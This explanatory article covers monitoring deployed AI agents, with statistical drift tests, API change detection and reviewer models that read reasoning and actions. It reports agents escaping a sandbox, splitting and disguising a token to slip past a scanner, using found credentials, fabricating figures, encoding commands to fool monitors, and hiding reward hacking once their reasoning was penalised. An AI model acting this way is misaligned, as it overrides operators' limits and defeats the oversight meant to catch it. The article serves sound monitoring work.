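# Monitoring deployed AI systems for off-track behaviour, and who should run the monitors

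## What can go wrong after release, and what can be watched

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves in use to catch failures that earlier testing missed. A monitor is any program that scores a running system's behaviour or internal state and can flag off-track behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer, deployer or user intended. Engineers monitored live software for faults long before modern AI, but an AI system can fail while every server runs normally, because the failure is in what the system writes or does.

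An online shop might use an agent for customer service. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so this one can look up orders and issue refunds as well as write replies. The organisation that trained the model is its developer, and the shop is the deployer because it uses the model in its own product. The operator is whichever of the two runs the deployed system, or both. The customer is the end user. An auditor is an outside party that checks the system or its monitoring and does not report only to the operator.

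Suppose the shop tested the agent on a few hundred sample conversations before launch and it did well on all of them. It can still go off track later if its inputs or the model change, or if it takes actions nobody asked for.

Inputs can go wrong through something as small as a typo. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its service agent in July 2026. An email had said that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, when the company meant $69.50 for 48. When a customer queried the increase, the agent confirmed it. New inputs did more damage at a drinks manufacturer, according to a CNBC story retold in *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See* (Bowling, 2026). The manufacturer's AI system stopped recognising the company's products after a switch to holiday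 labels, treated the packaging as an error and ordered hundreds of thousands of extra cans. Engineers use the word drift for a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between them.

The model behind the agent can also change, often on the developer's schedule. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used AI judges to read real ChatGPT conversations and diagnose what had gone wrong. The judges detected differences between model versions from the text alone. GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, but more of its failures concerned tone, and GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. An upgrade that is better on average can still cause problems for an organisation that designed its prompts and tests around the old version.

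Agents can also exceed their instructions. An IBM executive has described a customer-service agent that began approving refunds outside company policy. As TinyFish retells it, a customer received a refund and left a good review, and the agent then granted refunds freely because they were associated with good reviews. Satisfaction scores rose, so the dashboard showed no problem. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) gives what appears to be the same story. Both versions are second-hand, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

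Better-documented cases come from OpenAI's own *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), which introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises them. In one, a user asked for the names and IDs of lakes above a certain size. The agent found the answer with a short program, but the instructions called for a browser citation, so without asking, it uploaded the file to the internet to cite it. In another, a model working on a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Cases like these count as misalignment, which means a model pursues something other than what someone asked or permitted it to do.

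The same symptom can have any of these causes. A jump in refunds may come from a faulty batch of goods, a new model version, or an agent that has stopped applying the policy, and each needs a different remedy. It is hard to say how often deployments fail. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that, in a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-communications agent. But Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells communications software, and companies roll back products for many reasons.

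### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

A test suite is a sample, and usually a small one. Suppose the shop's agent makes a serious error in one conversation out of 10,000. A thousand test conversations have roughly a 10% chance of showing that error at least once (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). If the shop then handles 50,000 conversations a day, the error will occur about five times a day. The calculation also overstates the chance of catching the error in testing, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones.

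Tests before release often don't show how a system will behave in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests leave out much of how people use a system. They also note that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, so a system may fail a test question it previously passed. OpenAI, in a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, accepts that nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet. Some errors come to light only through a user's reaction. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The assistant supplied code that removed entire rows, and the fault emerged when the user ran it and complained of losing everything.

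Some failures appear only when a model works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which call for a submission on the public code site GitHub. It found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Finding the weakness took this model an hour, so a ten-minute test would have missed the failure.

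OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that a series of individually acceptable steps could add up to something no one would have approved. It paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests before restoring limited use. As the models improved on those tests, they also behaved more safely in production, which supports better tests as well as monitoring.

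Models can also recognise that they are being tested. A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reported by The Decoder, tried training methods against scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and found signs that the models were aware of the testing. This casts doubt on good test results, since a model might behave well only because it recognises the test.

However, in a later OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were of some use for ranking models. They were much less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave once released, since they can overestimate or underestimate that rate.

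Monitoring real use can also miss problems. OpenAI notes that rare failures may appear only after long observation, and that when safeguards block an action, they also hide what the model would have done next.

### The signals a monitor can read

The most familiar signal is the text that goes into and comes out of a system. A monitor can track simple statistics, such as the share of conversations that end in a refund, or assess what the text means. Sheahan's judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The deployer normally holds the text of all conversations. A developer that hosts the model may also hold it, within the limits of its privacy commitments, while an end user sees only their own conversations. Once a developer publishes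 a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can run a copy, and the developer doesn't see that copy's output.

Text alone can mislead. The invented earnings figures for the California county looked like an ordinary answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In one of the long runs that OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model disguised the credential and wrote in its reasoning that this was to get it past the scanner. Reasoning is not guaranteed to be this revealing, and researchers use the word monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers can read their own models' reasoning in full, but end users and deployers that rent a closed model often see a summary at most.

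An agent also leaves a record of its actions, including which tools it called, which files it changed and what results it got. This record, together with the messages and reasoning, makes up the agent's trajectory. Actions can reveal a misunderstanding that isn't visible in the final answer. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor that reviewed tool use and reasoning together after each session ended. Logs belong to whoever runs the tools, which for the shop's refund tool is the shop. A large system's logs may be scattered over many machines, and Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of assembling them among the barriers to monitoring.

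The remaining signal is inside the model. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the fragments that came before. These lists are called the model's activations. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, and repeats the process. People can't interpret activations by looking at them, but researchers can use labelled examples to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property from them, such as whether the text concerns a cyberattack.

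Probes are now used on deployed systems. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI uses them as a first screen on much of its agent traffic, before an AI reviewer examines the conversation, reasoning and tool use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes similar screens at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those are meant to detect people misusing the model, such as for help with weapons or hacking, rather than misalignment. Only a party that runs the model on its own machines can record the activations that probes read. This can be the developer or a deployer that has downloaded an open-weight model, but not a business that rents a model over the internet.

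### Measuring how good a monitor is

Most monitors produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold the operator picks. In an example with invented counts, the shop's agent completes 10,000 runs, 100 of which are truly off track.

| | Off track | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are off track. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of off-track cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, the rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly off track, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Most of the cases sent to reviewers are therefore false alarms, and if the detection and false-alarm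 rates stay the same, that share grows as failures get rarer.

All three figures depend on the threshold. AUROC does not. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random off-track case above a random normal one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Say two off-track runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The off-track run has the higher score in five of them, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

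In live use, reviewers see only the flagged row of the table, so the 20 misses go unnoticed among 9,702 normal runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI admits it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring of coding agents misses on open-ended real traffic. Published detection rates therefore usually come from test sets that someone labelled in advance.

### What practitioners told NIST

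The broadest survey of the field so far is NIST AI 800-4, which NIST published in March 2026. Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material from both into six categories of monitoring.

For the shop, functionality monitoring would check whether the agent still works as intended, and operational monitoring would check whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human-factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of what customers get. Security monitoring covers attacks, misuse and, in this scheme, deceptive behaviour by the model itself. Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws and policies, and large-scale impacts monitoring checks whether it promotes human flourishing. Drift falls mainly under functionality.

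Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Attendees said they lacked standards to monitor against, were often unsure what to measure, and did not know what to do with an anomaly once they had found one. Several complained of the cost. Others said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, which is the shop's changed-model problem from the deployer's side.

This evidence comes from notes of discussions among interested participants, and it shows what worried them. The authors did not test any monitoring method, and the number of remarks on a subject is a poor measure of how serious it is. The literature review also stops at June 2025, a year before OpenAI published its account of long-running agents.

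Attendees also repeatedly raised the issue of responsibility, asking who should do the monitoring and who could act on the results. They asked how to reduce the burden on end users and how to make outside evaluations more than one-off events. Rao and colleagues list all of these as open questions.

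## Detecting drift in inputs and outputs with statistics

The easiest way to notice that a system has gone off track is to count features of its inputs and outputs and compare the counts with those from an earlier period. An operator chooses a reference period and what to measure, tests whether live data differ from the reference by more than chance would produce, and then looks for the cause.

For the online shop, a good reference period is a time when staff checked that the agent worked properly, because a fault already present then won't show up as a change. It should cover whole weeks, since weekend customers may ask different things from weekday ones. A fixed reference slowly goes out of date, but one that rolls forward each day absorbs slow drift and hides it. Practitioners find this step hard, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps they reported.

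The shop could then measure the mix of requests, the length of replies, the share of conversations that end in a refund and the share that the agent hands to a person. The choice of measures matters because, in the story of the agent that gave refunds too freely, satisfaction scores improved, while a count of refunds would have shown the problem.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Input drift is a change in a system's inputs, while concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers. A rise in refund requests after Christmas is input drift, and a shop's AI agent may handle all of them well. If the shop then shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers may ask the same questions as before, but many of the right answers have changed. An agent that still follows the old policy will give the same replies in the same proportions, so no count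 of inputs or outputs will change.

An operator needs the correct answers to detect concept drift, and these often arrive late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in credit scoring. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% of defaulting within 12 months, it should see about five defaults, but it must wait the full 12 months to count them. If ten customers default, people with the same characteristics may have become riskier, or the bank may have attracted a different mix of people.

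Banks watch the mix in the meantime because they can see it early, but risk can change while the mix stays stable, and the mix can also change harmlessly. For example, if a new lender runs credit checks on everyone, all applicants have an extra enquiry on their files and the model scores them as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

Hospitals can face a similar delay in learning that a model has failed. For many uses of language models, nobody ever records the correct answer. The shop can partly make up for this by having staff grade a random sample of conversations. But if they grade 200 a week and the true error rate is 5%, the weekly figure will vary by chance between roughly 2% and 8%, so a single week's grades will reveal only a large deterioration.

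### The population stability index

The usual measure of a changed mix in banking is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the data into bins, which can be ranges of a number or categories of request. With e as a bin's share in the reference period and a as its live share,

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose 50% of the shop's reference conversations concerned delivery, 30% products and 20% refunds. This week the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

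| Request | Reference share (e) | Live share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.053 |
| Products | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.000 |
| Refunds | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.084 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.137 |

The two factors in each term have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another, and the index is zero only if all the shares match.

As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. These cut-offs vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2. The shop's 0.137 counts as a small change, yet refund requests have risen by three-quarters, which could matter a great deal to the people who process them. The index measures how far the mix has moved but does not measure whether the agent's answers are still right.

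Du Pisanie and colleagues also point out that the cut-offs don't account for the amount of data or the number of bins. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of live cases. With 20 bins and 200 conversations, that is 0.095, almost at the first cut-off. They suggest instead using a program to draw thousands of samples of the same size from the reference shares and count how often the index is at least as high as the real one. For the shop's three categories, 40 conversations would give 0.137 or more by chance about one time in 15. With 400 conversations, an index that high would almost never occur by chance.

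A category missing from the reference makes the index infinite, because the formula divides by zero. This makes the index hard to use in cases like the drinks manufacturer's holiday labels, where the new input was the problem. An operator should count new categories separately.

### Two-sample tests

Sorting measurements into bins loses detail. A two-sample test can compare the unbinned measurements from two periods. It estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both periods had the same distribution.

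For example, four replies from the shop's reference period might have 41, 44, 47 and 52 words, and four live replies 50, 55, 58 and 61. The averages are 46 and 56, a difference of 10. If nothing has changed, the label "live" is arbitrary, so the analyst can run a permutation test, which pools the eight numbers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, four give a difference of at least 10 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or about 0.057, which is just above the customary limit of 0.05 even though the live replies are more than a fifth longer on average. With thousands of replies, a program shuffles the labels at random many times instead of listing every split.

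Large samples create the opposite problem, because tests can then detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5%, with 100,000 people in each sample. They apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and get a p-value of 0.15%. By that standard the change is almost certainly real, but its PSI is about 0.0001, so it is almost certainly unimportant. An operator therefore needs to look at the size of a change as well as its p-value.

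Repetition adds false alarms too. A daily test with a limit of 0.05 will flag about 18 days a year when nothing is wrong.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A small but lasting shift can stay within normal variation every day. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, can detect such a shift by keeping a running sum. Each day the operator adds that day's value to the sum, then subtracts the normal average and a small allowance. If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a limit.

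Suppose 4.0% of the shop's conversations normally end in a refund, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The shop wants to catch a lasting rise of 0.5 points, so it sets the allowance at half that rise, 0.25, and the limit at 2.0.

| Day | Refund share (%) | Share − 4.0 − 0.25 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
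| 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 0.35 | 2.10 |

The alarm comes on day 8. A rule that flags any single day more than three standard deviations above normal would have needed 5.5%, so it would never have triggered. The sum was last at zero on day 2, so the shop should look for a change around day 3, such as a faulty batch or a new model version. A second sum in the opposite direction detects falls.

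A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. The method also assumes that one day's variation is independent of the next day's, so the shop must first correct for weekends and sales.

### Text and fixed prompts

A language model outputs text, which has no ready-made bins. The shop can have a classifier label each conversation by topic and then use any of the methods above. It can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The analyst can average the lists for each of two periods, measure the distance between the averages, and use a permutation test to check whether that distance is larger than chance would explain.

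Embedding distances are good at detecting changes in subject or tone but poor at detecting factual errors. A message offering 24 toilet rolls for $69.50 will have nearly the same embedding as one offering 48. The operator also needs to keep the embedding model fixed, because changing it will change the distances even if the messages stay the same.

In live traffic, the questions and the model can change at the same time. The operator can separate the two effects by running a fixed set of prompts on a schedule. If live replies change while replies to the fixed prompts stay the same, the more likely cause is a change in what customers ask. If both change, the more likely cause is the model or its settings. *ChatLog* (2023), an early effort of this kind, put questions from 21 language benchmarks to ChatGPT daily and monthly. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40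 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known comparison on fixed prompts is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

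Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers thought it proved. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version of GPT-4 could really do the task.

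The figures above come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers are composite. The March model still scored 84% there, which does not fit the claim that it was simply guessing. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor removed composites with small factors, but Chen and colleagues did not, and a number that ends in 0 is easy to recognise as composite. The June result does look like a change in behaviour. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, and always answering "composite" would score 50%.

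The programming result supports the critics more clearly. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June model's success rate was 70%, compared with 52% in March. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

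A change in a model's behaviour can harm a deployer as much as a lost ability. If a shop's refund tool expects only an order number and the new model adds a friendly sentence, the refund fails. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products built on AI models.

The study also measured how much answers varied by chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness could not account for the difference. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The average score did not show most of these changes because new errors had partly replaced old ones.

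### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. A business that uses a model through an API, which lets its software send requests and receive replies, may not be told when the model changes. The provider might switch to a compressed copy of the model to save money, or alter its behaviour by mistake. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

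*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether an API is serving the same model as a trusted copy. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several replies from each, and counts the positions at which each pair of replies to the same prompt matches. The test statistic is the average count within one set plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the sets. If replies match in 30 positions on average within each set and 22 between them, the statistic is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. It should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. To see how large a value chance can produce, the auditor can recalculate it using repeated samples from the trusted copy alone, or after randomly shuffling the labels that show which set each reply came from.

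In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected compression and watermarking (hidden marks in the text) at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of compression. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints, each a provider's version of one of four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

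An endpoint can be flagged without being worse. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the statistical distance and the difference in accuracy. Customers of a closed model also have no trusted copy to compare against, so they can only compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones.

Later methods made constant checking much cheaper. The 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the first fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the method compares their averages with a permutation test. On small models the researchers had deliberately altered, it reached an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao's test. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter,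 a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

They also watched 189 real endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider they asked confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two did not reply.

The 2026 method needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts on which two possible first fragments are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model starts its reply to most prompts with the same fragment every time, and a small change to the model won't alter that. On a tied prompt the reply varies, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find such prompts, the program sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that get different replies. It records 50 replies to each as a reference and later collects three more at a time. If a prompt that used to get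 two different replies now gets only one, the model may have changed. An evenly tied prompt would get three identical replies by chance a quarter of the time, so the method uses several prompts.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The other seven lack such direct confirmation, so the trial gives little evidence of how often the method is wrong in live use.

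A dishonest provider is harder to catch because it could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the proper model, or send only a share of requests to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a test for such partial substitution, notes that no single response can reveal it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found replies that differed from the official ones. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the result covers only the samples tested.

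### Failures that leave the averages unchanged

All these methods compare groups of cases, so they are bad at detecting rare failures. If the shop's one-in-10,000 error is a wrongly granted refund, it adds five refunds a day to the usual 2,000 or so (4% of 50,000 conversations). The daily total already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 44. Even if nothing else changed, the shop would need almost two years of data before the extra refunds stood out at three standard deviations.

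Averages over many runs can miss a failure that happens only once. OpenAI's long-running model got past its sandbox to open a public submission on GitHub in a single run, and an average over other runs would not have revealed the problem in time. A fixed prompt set can also miss deliberate misbehaviour, because a model may recognise the prompts as a test. A monitor has to examine individual runs to catch failures like these.

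## Using a second model to review reasoning and actions

The shop can't pay people to read 50,000 conversations a day, but it can give the job to another language model. This reviewer model receives the record of one run and written instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict. The judges that Sheahan used on ChatGPT conversations were reviewer models.

The operator first chooses what the reviewer reads, which could be the agent's replies, its actions and their results, its chain of thought, or the whole trajectory. The operator then writes a policy for what to flag. The shop might tell the reviewer to flag any run in which the agent gets around a limit, uses access nobody gave it, or misreports what it did, but to ignore honest mistakes. The reviewer usually returns a score or a category with a short explanation.

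In an invented example, a customer asks for a refund on an $84 coffee grinder that arrived broken. The shop lets the agent refund up to $50, and staff must approve anything larger.

| Step | Written reasoning | Action and result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the order details. | Looks up the order and finds one grinder at $84 |
| 2 | It arrived broken, so I should refund it. | Requests an $84 refund, which the tool rejects for lack of approval |
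| 3 | The limit applies to each refund. Two of $42 will avoid it. | Refunds $42 |
| 4 | Now the other half. | Refunds $42 |
| 5 | I can tell the customer. | Replies that the $84 refund is on its way |

A reviewer that reads only the reply sees a polite and true message. The actions include two equal refunds straight after a rejection, which looks suspicious, but the agent might have mistaken the rejection for a technical fault. The reasoning in step 3 shows whether it did, so a reviewer that reads the whole trajectory could return "bypassed an approval limit, moderate severity" and cite that step.

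The result also depends on when the reviewer runs. A check before each action can prevent harm, but it makes the customer wait. If the reviewer sees only the proposed action, it will approve both refunds, because each is under $50. If it also sees the earlier steps and the reasoning, it can stop the first payment. A review after each turn, once the agent has replied to the customer, comes too late to stop this refund but can stop the agent before it handles another request. A review after the whole run delays nobody and covers the full record, but by then the shop may have to ask for its money back.

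Unlike a refund counter, a reviewer model reads text, much of which the agent wrote. It may be misled if the agent describes a harmful step as harmless, or if an email or web page that the agent opened contains hidden instructions. The shop should therefore test the reviewer on runs that staff have already labelled before relying on it.

### The 2025 study of coding agents

The current practice goes back largely to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They were training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For each task, the agent received partly written software and instructions to make it pass all its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. The agent could write the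 missing code or cheat by disabling the tests. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

The reviewer was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. The researchers compared a version that read only the agent's actions, such as code changes and commands, with one that also read its reasoning. The version that read the reasoning caught far more of the cheating and missed almost nothing that the other caught. The agent often stated its plans openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Such statements are easy to spot, whereas even a skilled programmer might struggle to find a deliberate fault in 10,000 lines of new code.

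Baker and colleagues then tried to improve the agent by lowering its reward whenever its reasoning triggered the reviewer's alarm. The penalised agent cheated less than an unpenalised one and completed more tasks honestly, but the reviewer missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one run without the penalty, the agent wrote that it would make the software skip every test, and then did so. In a run with the penalty, the agent reasoned at length about how a counter ought to behave, then replaced the test's check with a line that does nothing.

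That training would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by the number of alarms. The result has an important limit, because the reviewer in the penalty experiment read only the reasoning. A reviewer that also read the code might have detected a test that no longer checked anything. OpenAI still advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

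### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

By March 2026 OpenAI was applying the method to its employees' everyday use of coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, reviewed everything the agent had read, written and done. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The company aimed to get the more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

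Tarre reports that in five months the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. There was less than one moderate alert for every 10,000 trajectories. Some agents had encoded their commands so that monitors would not recognise them. Others had called further copies of themselves to get round a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. After an automated loop had asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began writing fake instructions to the user, including a command to delete access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack.

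OpenAI concluded that its agents were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task. It found no sign of aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation, and no real case of sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The absence of top-severity alerts could mean that nothing that serious happened, or that the reviewer had a blind spot. The reviewer flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and found others. But this is an easy test, since employees are most likely to report the failures that are easiest to notice.

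A reviewer might also cover for an agent built on the same or a similar model. If a model did have hidden aims, a copy of it might not report them. OpenAI's researchers accept this concern but prefer their strongest model as the main reviewer, partly because the misbehaviour they mostly see is an obsession with finishing the task. They also run each trajectory past several monitors, some of them older models. By October 2026, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring into a four-layer system.

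### Runs that last for hours or days

Reviewing each action separately works badly on long runs, as OpenAI learned from a long-running model it described in July 2026. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked its access token. It then split the token in two, disguised both parts and had its program join them later. The complete token never appeared in one place, so a scanner that looks for complete tokens would miss it. A reviewer that reads the whole run can connect the two parts with the earlier block and the model's stated aim of getting past the scanner.

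After pausing access to the model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and can stop the session. The monitor then alerts the user, who can examine the record and let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitor has the history that a check on a single action lacks, and it can act before the end of a run that may last for weeks.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine. In another, it looked through other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. The kill command did no damage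 only because it timed out, so its "low severity" rating partly reflects luck. A replay also can't reproduce a run exactly, since the model may act differently the second time.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that this cycle of release and repair can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching individual symptoms has a "time bomb". OpenAI describes doing some of both. It trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs, which addresses a cause, but it based its new tests on incidents it had already seen, and the next one may not resemble them.

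### The case for relying on written reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons for a reviewer to take a model's reasoning seriously. Training normally grades only the final result, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain steps the model actually uses.

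*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures monitorability by multiplying the detection rate by the share of normal cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 80% of off-track cases and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones scores 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no normal case unflagged.

The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change one thing, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which solution the model followed. The rest use behaviour that researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and test whether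 the monitor can predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. An operator could therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can perform nearly as well and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

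Follow-up questions also helped. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the response. Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about the question, since the models were less forthcoming in their answers. An operator could ask such questions only about suspicious runs.

Results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on one test of whether models adjust their answers to please the user. OpenAI also warns that models may recognise these evaluations as tests, so the scores may not apply to real use.

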